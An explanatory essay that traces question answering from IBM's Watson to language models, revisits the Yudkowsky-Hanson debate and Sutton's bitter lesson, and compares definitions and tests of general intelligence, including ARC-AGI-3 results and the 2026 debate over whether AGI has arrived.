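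Suppose the weights for shared words, matching sequences and grammar are 1, 1 and 4, and b is −4. If Nixon scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum is 1.3 and the confidence is 79%. If Ford scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is −1.5 and the confidence is 18%. These numbers are invented, and Watson's real model had several layers and used different weights for different kinds of clue.

Watson's last step was to decide whether to buzz. Answering an $800 clue with confidence p gains an average of 800 × (2p − 1) dollars, which is about $460 at 79% confidence and a loss of $160 at 40%. Based on this calculation alone, a player should buzz whenever confidence is above 50%, but Watson's decision also depended on the state of the game.

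### Four years of work and a televised match

IBM already had a question-answering system that four people had developed over six years. It ranked among the best in government-run evaluations, but on Jeopardy! clues it was right 13% of the time. The team spent many months adding algorithms from published research, with little effect, and in late 2007 switched to the design described above.

By the end of 2008, Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 70% of those right, but each clue took two hours on a single processor. Because Watson could score candidate answers separately, the engineers spread the work over 2,500 processor cores. A perfect split would have cut the time to 2.9 seconds per clue, and in practice Watson took between three and five. In *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, Welty reports about two seconds per clue on a later system with 3,000 cores.

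In 2010 Watson attempted 70% of the clues and got about 85% of those right. Winning human players typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85 to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who once won 74 games in a row, answered 62% on average and got 92% of those right. The comparison slightly favors Watson, because human contestants often know an answer but lose the race to the buzzer, whereas IBM's test let Watson answer whenever it was confident enough.

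Watson's team was small for what it achieved, but it used a great deal of computing. Ferrucci (2013), who led the team, recalled that he first persuaded about a dozen scientists to join and that the team grew to 25 over almost four years. They ran more than 5,500 experiments averaging about 2,000 processor hours each. That is about 11 million hours in total, which would take a single processor over 1,200 years.

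Many of the improvements came from studying individual mistakes. One clue asked what had "ended" in a 1918 New York Times headline that deserved an exclamation point. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence", but the correct answer was the First World War, so the engineers gave more weight to dates. As they fixed the common errors, further gains got smaller because the remaining problems were either very hard or peculiar to a few clues.

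The match took place at an IBM laboratory on 14 January 2011 and was broadcast a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for the other champion, Brad Rutter. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound. In a round where every player must answer, Watson famously gave Toronto as its response to a clue about American cities, though it had bet only $947. The tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are much better evidence of Watson's ability than a two-game match, which is a small sample.

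IBM hoped the design would carry over to other subjects, and one early experiment was encouraging. In 2008 the team tried Watson on the questions from the government evaluations, which have a simpler form. Without changes, it got about 35% right. The team then spent a few weeks adding components for those questions and retraining the final scoring, after which Watson got more than 60% right. So the framework was reusable, at least for a closely related task, but people had to supply new parts each time.

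### Watson in medicine

Ferrucci next wanted to build a machine that would help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. It would suggest several possibilities, show the evidence for each and request the facts that would best distinguish them. IBM centred its plans for Watson on medicine and used the name for a range of products, some of which had little in common with the quiz player.

The best-known project, with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, cost more than $62 million and ended without a system in regular use with patients. The university's auditors published these costs in 2017 after examining contracts and spending, and expressly did not judge the science. Another product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. According to internal IBM documents reported by the health news outlet STAT in 2018, it made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, and doctors had trained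 it largely on a small number of invented cases. In one example, it recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a hypothetical patient who was already bleeding. The documents did not show that anyone had been harmed. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to an investment firm in 2022.

Some of the trouble was commercial, but recommending cancer treatments was also a very different task from answering Jeopardy! clues. A clue has one short answer that somebody has usually written down, and IBM had many thousands of old clues with their answers. A cancer patient may have several defensible treatments, the relevant facts are scattered through untidy records, and the right answer can change when a new trial comes out. Nobody had a large answer key from which Watson could learn how to weigh the evidence.

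### One network trained to predict text

The systems that replaced Watson's kind of pipeline start from a much simpler exercise. A large language model reads a stretch of text and estimates, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training compares the estimate with the real next word and computes an error:

error = −ln(probability given to the real next word)

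Suppose the text reads "Ford pardoned Richard" and the network gives "Nixon" a probability of 0.2 as the next word. The error is 1.61. Training then adjusts the weights slightly. If the probability rises to 0.8, the error falls to 0.22. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of words or more.

The network learns facts and rules of grammar without being told which ones to learn. For example, a network that often confuses the person pardoning with the person pardoned will predict many sentences badly, so training pushes it to distinguish them. In Watson, a programmer had to write a grammar scorer to make this distinction.

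Most language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. At each position in the text, the network computes how relevant each earlier word is and uses more information from the more relevant words. Training also sets the weights that determine relevance.

A network with only this training continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of its answers, and developers adjust it to produce more of the kind people prefer. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers automatically, so developers have the model try problems and reward it for answers that pass, a method called reinforcement learning.

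In 2020 OpenAI reported results for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz websites, GPT-3 answered 71% correctly without a search engine or training specific to the task. It was given only some sample questions and answers before each question. Its score was slightly higher than that of a system that was trained for such questions and searched Wikipedia. On another collection, of questions people had typed into Google, GPT-3 scored 30% and the system that searched Wikipedia scored 45%.

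### The stages that came back

The second result helps explain why developers soon gave language models a search step again. A network's weights contain nothing about events after its training and store rare facts unreliably. When a fact is missing, the model may still give a fluent false answer, because it learned to produce plausible text. If the software first finds relevant documents and puts them before the question, the model can draw on them and the user can check them.

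| Stage in Watson | A language model alone | Many current products |
|---|---|---|
| Search stored sources | None; facts are in the weights | Search the web or a set of documents |
| Analyse grammar and answer type | No separate stage | No separate stage |
| Generate many candidates | Writes one answer | Sometimes generate several |
| Score each candidate with special programs | None | Sometimes check with a second model or a program |
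| Estimate confidence and decide whether to answer | None | Partly trained to admit uncertainty or decline |

Products also let the model call other programs, such as a calculator. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. Watson's engineers decided in advance when each program would run, whereas a language model usually chooses which tool to use and what input to give it. One model can do this for both tax and chemistry questions.

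Most products have not brought back the grammar and answer-type programs, in which people had tried to spell out how language works. The parts that came back mostly give the model something its weights cannot provide, such as today's news or exact arithmetic.

Estimating how likely an answer is to be right remains difficult. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, before tuning, gave probabilities on a multiple-choice test that closely matched how often it was right, and that tuning made the match worse. Watson's designers had built the whole system around deciding when not to answer, whereas language models came to handle a much wider range of questions before anyone had an equally good way to make that decision for them.

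Ordinary trivia is now too easy to separate the leading models, so researchers write harder questions. GPQA, published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right, and skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored about 39%. By the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90% on a selection of 198 of these questions, chosen partly because outsiders had found them hard. Some of the questions may have leaked into training text, but scores have risen similarly on many other tests, and by 2026 question writers had largely turned to research-level problems. A multiple-choice test is still much easier than working in a cancer clinic, because someone has already decided what the question is and listed the right answer among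 the options.

### Yudkowsky's case for insight

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the fullest argument over insight and engineering, first on the blog they shared in 2008 and again on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, which was mainly about "foom", a very fast intelligence explosion in a single AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting this to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Much of the debate depended on whether a small group could find an idea powerful enough to put it far ahead of everyone else.

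In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky held that intelligence is the ability to learn many things rather than knowledge of many things. He thought this ability was mostly architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture was mostly deep insight. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but no science, which suggests that a modest change of design can bring an enormous gain in general ability. He also compared AI research with alchemy. Alchemists memorised long lists of uses for acid and thought their goal was merely difficult, but a great deal became easier once chemists understood atoms and molecules.

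Yudkowsky's favourite bad example was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had been entering common-sense facts by hand since the 1980s. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random string to see what it could still do. He expected Cyc to retain a little logic and counting, but nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that a person whose words were all scrambled couldn't hold a conversation either.

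Language models support Yudkowsky's side of this exchange. They receive each word as an arbitrary number, and if developers shuffled the numbers consistently before training, the network would learn just as well. Whatever the network can do with "Nixon" comes from learning how that word's number relates to others. A general learning method succeeded where decades of entering facts by hand had not, much as his view of intelligence would suggest.

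But Yudkowsky misjudged where the method would come from. He described telling an enthusiast that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, and he mocked the plan to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available networks on it. He wanted researchers to understand intelligence first. The people who built language models understood the training procedure very well but could say little about how the finished weights produced a particular answer. Yudkowsky had allowed that some methods, such as copying the brain or simulating evolution, might work without understanding, so the success of neural networks does not contradict everything he said. It also does not resolve his other complaint, that people who don't know how their AI works can't predict that it will behave well.

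He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a human. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments, while a child encounters roughly 100 million words by the early teens. More efficient designs may come, but the first widely useful general models were trained on more text than any person could read.

### Hanson's case for accumulated content

Hanson believed that useful systems depend on many details that no flash of insight can supply. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had seen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone and planned to use his tools to build better ones, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought a demonstration of modern software would hardly have helped them, because good tools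 also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

He thought minds were like cities in this respect. Nobody has a deep theory of why New York works, and a planner who redesigned it from scratch would probably get too many details wrong. Humans may have pulled ahead of chimpanzees without any great difference in brain design, because language let them pass on and accumulate what they learned.

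Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) cites Watson, which had won *Jeopardy!* a few months earlier, as evidence that recent successes came from combining many small contributions. He adds that most successes in AI arrive when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. Watson fits this account, since its engineers assumed from the start that no single algorithm would be enough, and it ran on thousands of processors.

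But the example was a poor guide to the following decade, because the next big advance in question answering did without most of Watson's small contributions. Hanson had also admired Cyc's "truly spectacular" size, and in 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Current models make that claim look much less plausible, even if one doubts that they are at human level in everything.

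Hanson can fairly reply that the data was not very raw. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of text from the web for GPT-3 and kept about 570 gigabytes after filtering, a little over 1%. The people who wrote the text had also already picked out what mattered and put it into words. In the debate, Hanson had explained that by content he meant anything that helps a system direct its attention well, and that an AI would need "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". A language model gets those chunks from its training text. He did not foresee that a program could pick up this content from ordinary prose, without anyone first translating it into a logical language.

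Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how easily AIs could share what they learn. Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs would struggle to do so because each would have its own internal language, while Hanson expected commercial developers to settle on common standards. Developers did converge on the transformer, and they freely borrow each other's published methods. As Yudkowsky's argument implies, one model's weights are still useless in a model of a different shape. But developers now routinely train models on text written by other models, so English serves as a workable standard for sharing content between them.

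### XiXiDu's modules and Sutton's computation

XiXiDu had pointed to Watson's many algorithms as a sign that AGI would take a large organisation. The best version of this argument starts from the failures of IBM's team, who had decades of published research to draw on but found that the pieces did not work when combined. They learned which ideas helped only by testing whole systems over a long period with a great deal of hardware, and no one could have worked this out by thought alone.

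This is right about the organisation but wrong about the modules. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, published a working version of the earlier model GPT-2 in which the network and the training loop take about 300 lines of code each. On eight high-end processors, it could reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in about four days. A good student can read it all in an afternoon. A leading model also requires a huge collection of filtered text, thousands of specialised chips working together for months, and staff to find out why a training run has gone wrong. XiXiDu's list of what progress would require, from supercomputer experiments to debugging, has held up well, except that research on the brain contributed less.

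*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers an explanation of why a single trained model replaced the separate modules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later stalls, and a more general method that makes better use of computation overtakes those programs. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the annoyance of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that had expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. General methods overtake the others because computation keeps getting cheaper, and a method that can use more of it keeps improving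 after researchers have run out of knowledge to add.

The edge histograms that neural networks replaced in pedestrian detection are another case, and Watson seems to be one too. Its progress slowed in 2010 as its remaining errors became more specialised, which is the plateau Sutton describes. GPT-3, by contrast, had a design very similar to GPT-2's but over 100 times as many weights, and it was much more capable. Sutton and Hanson both give hardware more credit than new architecture.

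Sutton's argument has limits. He wanted machines that discover things for themselves, and objected to machines "which contain what we have discovered". A network trained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered, so language models only partly support his view. Training by trial and reward is closer to what he wanted, but it usually starts from a network already trained on human writing. His examples are also mostly tasks with plentiful data or a clear score. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computation keep succeeding and asks which problems this holds for. The medical version of Watson shows why the question matters. A learning method needs data to learn from, and more processors would not have produced reliable outcomes for patients whose cases the doctors had made up.

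Computation also needed ideas before it could be useful. Those ideas would fit on one page: training by small corrections to the weights, the transformer, predicting text as the training task, and tuning on human preferences. Yudkowsky's side expected a short list, but the ideas came from different groups over several decades, most were published openly, and none gave its inventors an unbeatable lead. Each became valuable when somebody had the money to run it at a large scale and the patience to get the details right. Making the ideas work took far more money and effort than coming up with them, contrary to the commenters who thought implementation would be child's play.

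Question answering can't settle the dispute for general intelligence, because a quiz question is over once someone answers it. In a later interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson emphasized the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated environments. A single trained network may come to do that too, but it would have to handle the rare cases that pedestrian detectors fail on, and a high exam score is weak evidence that it can.

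## What makes a system narrow or general

Almost everyone agrees that a chess program is narrow and a human being is general, but systems in between are harder to classify. A driverless taxi can handle a wide variety of street scenes, but it can only drive. A language model can discuss tax law and organic chemistry, but its weights don't change during a conversation. Whether such systems are general depends on what one measures, and researchers have proposed quite different measures.

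Early uses of the term "AGI" contain two ideas, and a system could fit one without fitting the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that would rival the human brain and could do almost any job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Goertzel. The book's requirements for such a system included learning to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built.

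### Success in every environment a computer can describe

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a formula for intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins money for each correct guess. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would keep track of the results and change the guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

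The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
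- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights are needed because an ordinary average over infinitely many environments is impossible. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

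This weighting gives specialists very low scores. Suppose there are only three environments, two simple ones that take 5 and 6 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 1,000. A chess program scores 0.1 in each simple environment and a perfect 1 at chess, while a basic learner that remembers which actions were rewarded scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The learner's total is 0.8 ÷ 32 + 0.6 ÷ 64, or about 0.034. The chess program's total is about 0.005, and its perfect chess adds only about 10^−301 to that. These figures are invented, but Legg and Hutter likewise rate the universal intelligence of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue as very low, below that of a learner that only keeps a table of past rewards.

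A pedestrian detector, Watson and a driverless taxi should all do equally badly. None could win a game whose only rule is to alternate between "up" and "down" unless an engineer rebuilt the system first. Real streets are far more complex than chess, so excellent driving would add even less to the total than excellent chess. A language model would do much better, because someone can describe the choices and report the rewards in text, and the model will usually find such a simple pattern after a few rounds.

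We cannot calculate how much better, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that it is not straightforward to build a practical test from the definition. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for any reasonable language, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

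The formula contains no reference to people, and Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, so some learning programs might score almost as well.

### How quickly a system learns

When a person plays excellent chess, we can safely infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argues that this inference fails for machines, since developers can give a program skill without making it good at learning. They can build in their own knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or supply enormous amounts of training data.

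OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, shows what the second method can produce. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet imagines a program that looks up the most similar situation in a giant table and copies the action stored with it. With enough entries, it could master any video game without any understanding that would help it play another.

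He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without some of its terms, his formula has this form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience))

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the test situations differ from what training could have taught. Prior knowledge and experience count only as far as they are relevant to the task. If two programs start with no knowledge of a card game and reach the same standard, one after 50 hands and the other after 50,000, the first is more intelligent with respect to that game. If the first had a table of good strategies built in, the comparison would be unfair.

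Chollet also describes levels of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling unseen cats from unseen dogs. A pedestrian detector is at this level, and the cars that failed to slow for reflective strips show that a system can fail even here. Watson is at this level too. It answered new clues, but they all came from one quiz show, and people had to add components before it did well on simpler questions from elsewhere.

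Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen and a Level 5 car, which could drive without human help anywhere a person could. Existing driverless taxis fall between this category and the one below it. They handle many surprises on the road, but only within their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which their makers intend them to work. Humans belong to the highest category, which Chollet calls extreme generalisation, because they can take up tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before.

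Language models are difficult to classify as narrow or general. In 2019 Chollet judged that neural networks achieved only local generalisation. A language model can now pick up an invented task from a few examples in its prompt. This looks like fast learning, but the speed may come from experience if the model's training text contained something similar. A fair application of the definition to language models therefore requires tasks that their training has not prepared them for.

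Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one, and it leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by the word. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion can be reduced to it. An experienced surgeon who learns slowly is still a better choice for an operation than a student who learns fast.

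### People as the yardstick

Other definitions are based on what people can do. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts systems in a table. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that the rows show performance, meaning how a system compares with people at a given task, and the columns show generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches the required standard.

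*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for each level of performance. An "Emerging" system is roughly equal to an unskilled person, a "Competent" one performs as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The levels apply to both narrow and general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes general systems as able to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

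Morris and colleagues class Deep Blue as a Virtuoso narrow system and Watson as a Competent narrow one. A pedestrian detector is plainly narrow. A driverless taxi is also narrow, and improving it would not make it general, because their general category covers non-physical tasks.

Later accounts disagree about where the table puts language models. *Characterizing AI Agents* reports that the models of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", whereas *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that current systems were "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level. Both readings have some basis because the original table lists language models twice, as Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, and as Emerging across the full range of tasks. A model can therefore fit both columns, which suggests that two are too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar objection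 by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who replaced the two categories with five levels of breadth.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors used psychology to make the human standard more exact. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential model of human mental abilities, and gave each a tenth of the total score. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both models did well on abilities that depend on knowledge but got almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

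A total of 57% does not mean that a system is 57% of the way to doing a person's work, because excellent mathematics cannot make up for forgetting every instruction. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that evidence that a test is valid for humans does not show that it measures the same property in an artificial system.

On this kind of profile, a pedestrian detector would earn points for a small part of visual processing, a driverless taxi for somewhat more vision and for speed, and Watson mainly for knowledge. Deep Blue would score close to zero because it could not take most of the tests. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a similar profile of ten faculties, which compares systems with adults who have completed secondary school. They give no overall score, and suggest that a system with a serious weakness in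 even one faculty will probably be unable to do some things that most people can.

### A difference of kind or of degree

All the measures so far allow for intermediate cases, but Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" implies a sharper division. The hypothesis, as repeated in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), is that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying much narrower ones. It is therefore mainly about research. It implies that improving pedestrian detectors is a different sort of work from trying to build AGI, but it gives no threshold at which a narrow system would become general.

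According to Goertzel, a narrow AI system's abilities are specific to a particular set of tasks, it cannot apply what it has learned in very different contexts, and a person usually has to reprogram it if the task changes even slightly. The detector, Watson, the taxi and Deep Blue all fit this description.

He also counted the language models of 2023 as narrow, though he preferred the term "closed-scope". They covered some of the tasks that people had already demonstrated on the internet. Even that range is so much broader than any individual's knowledge that users could easily mistake it for generality. He argued that humans are more open-ended, since many tasks now described online are ones nobody knew how to do a century ago.

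This would be a good test if anyone could apply it cleanly, but people's new work also usually recombines old work, so critics can describe almost any machine discovery as recombination. The hypothesis is also compatible with a continuous measure, just as ships can be listed in order of length even though building a rowing boat and building an oil tanker are different kinds of work.

### The same five systems under each definition

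The table compares the verdicts. The people who proposed the first three definitions judged Deep Blue themselves, and Morris and colleagues placed Watson in their own scheme. Most of the verdicts on language models also come from the people who proposed the definitions. All the other verdicts in the table follow from applying the definitions.

| System | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Goertzel |
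|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | Very low | Local generalisation | Narrow | Part of vision | Narrow |
| Watson | Very low | Local generalisation | Narrow, Competent | Mainly knowledge | Narrow |
| Driverless taxi | Very low | Between local and broad | Narrow | Vision and speed | Narrow |
| Deep Blue | Very low | Little or none | Narrow, Virtuoso | Almost nothing | Narrow |
| Language model | Higher, by an unknown amount | Local in 2019, now disputed | General, Emerging (2023) | Very uneven (2025) | Closed-scope (2023) |

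The definitions rank the narrow systems differently. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue's performance as outstanding, whereas Chollet would give the taxi more credit because it has to deal with events its makers did not plan for. Legg and Hutter's formula barely distinguishes the two. But nobody concludes that any of the four is general. Only the language model changes category from one definition to another. The dates in its row matter because the models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones assessed here.

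Under these definitions, great skill at one task is also poor evidence of breadth. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a perfect result in one environment can add no more than that environment's weight. A perfect score for one of Hendrycks's ten abilities adds 10 points out of 100. Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately, so a system can reach the highest performance level and still be classed as narrow. Chollet explains that skill can come without breadth because a process aimed at a single measure of success will take any shortcut that satisfies the measure.

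Researchers once thought that only a general system could play chess well. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. That is true of people, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with very little of this, and its builders had learned how to make a machine for chess and similar board games. According to Chollet, the only task that would require a general system is one that itself consists of learning a broad range of other tasks.

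### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to come close to that exception. In the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. To keep solvers from relying on acquired knowledge, the puzzles assume only what psychologists think humans are born with or develop very early, such as counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

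AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for several years, but *PotARCin* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated and asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. If intelligence means efficiency, these systems are not equally intelligent.

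ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small games. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions but no instructions, so it must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning before it can plan. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve all of the games, and the best AI model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

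Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation obtained that figure with its standard harness, the software that passes information to a model, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

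The right score depends on what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating whole systems, including their built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. A driverless taxi would be tested with its sensors and maps, so 99.9% is a reasonable figure for what Astra and its software can do together. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

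Either result is high enough to show that AI can learn an unfamiliar game. It is less clear how general this ability is. The test games are new to the model, but every developer has known since March what kind of games they are, and training on similar ones would be what Chollet calls "buying" skill. The outside evidence does not show how much of the rise came from such training. Aguilera Briones also notes that some critics suspect ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can work out small games with a few actions and quick feedback, which is much less than learning a profession.

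### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued that language models already show enough breadth and depth to qualify as generally intelligent. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual human has either. Part of their evidence was that models now pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

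In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that Chen and colleagues had weakened the definition of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests do not establish this. Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a test, and programs have passed versions of the Turing test with conversational tricks. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

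Their complaint about reliability is strong, and it is close to what Watson's designers worried about when they built a machine that could decline to answer. Two of their other arguments are weaker. First, they argue that behaviour alone cannot establish general intelligence, because similar behaviour can come from different mental processes. This is true of their example, pigeons that have learned to pick out photographs containing people. But they take the original meaning of AGI from Legg and Hutter, whose definition depends only on the rewards an agent earns, not on how it works inside. Second, they make an economic argument, citing an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. But firms can be slow to adopt a machine for many reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

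Their description of current systems as brittle in new situations also needs checking against newer results, and ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few tests that measure this directly. Gary Marcus, the best known of the three, did not change his mind. In September he disputed that Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived*, an article in the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

Aguilera Briones shows how much such a dispute depends on definitions. He checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family that counts broad task performance. It did not hold under the levels of Morris and colleagues, the ability profile or Chollet's learning efficiency. He could not reach a verdict under economic definitions, such as OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most economically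 valuable work, without evidence about jobs. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The result for learning efficiency rested partly on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, so it would need to be rechecked today.

### Strange intelligence

Both sides of that argument assume that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption. They agree that intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in many environments, but they see no principled way to weight the vast number of possible goals and environments. One scoring system might give a machine 3.56, and another, equally plausible, might give it a very different score.

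People find the limits of their own intelligence hard to notice because they treat their pattern of abilities as the natural one. Humans have poor working memory, cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads and would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses resemble ours and "strange" if they do not. They expect AI to remain strange because it will be far better than people at some things and worse at others, and will occasionally make mistakes that hardly any human would make.

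Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers as an example. Researchers can make a change to a picture that people can't see but that causes the classifier to label it completely differently. Critics have taken this as proof that the program understands nothing, but later experiments suggested that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that humans cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. This is a fair answer to someone who dismisses a whole system because of one absurd error, but it doesn't help a road worker in reflective strips, who needs the pedestrian detector to work.

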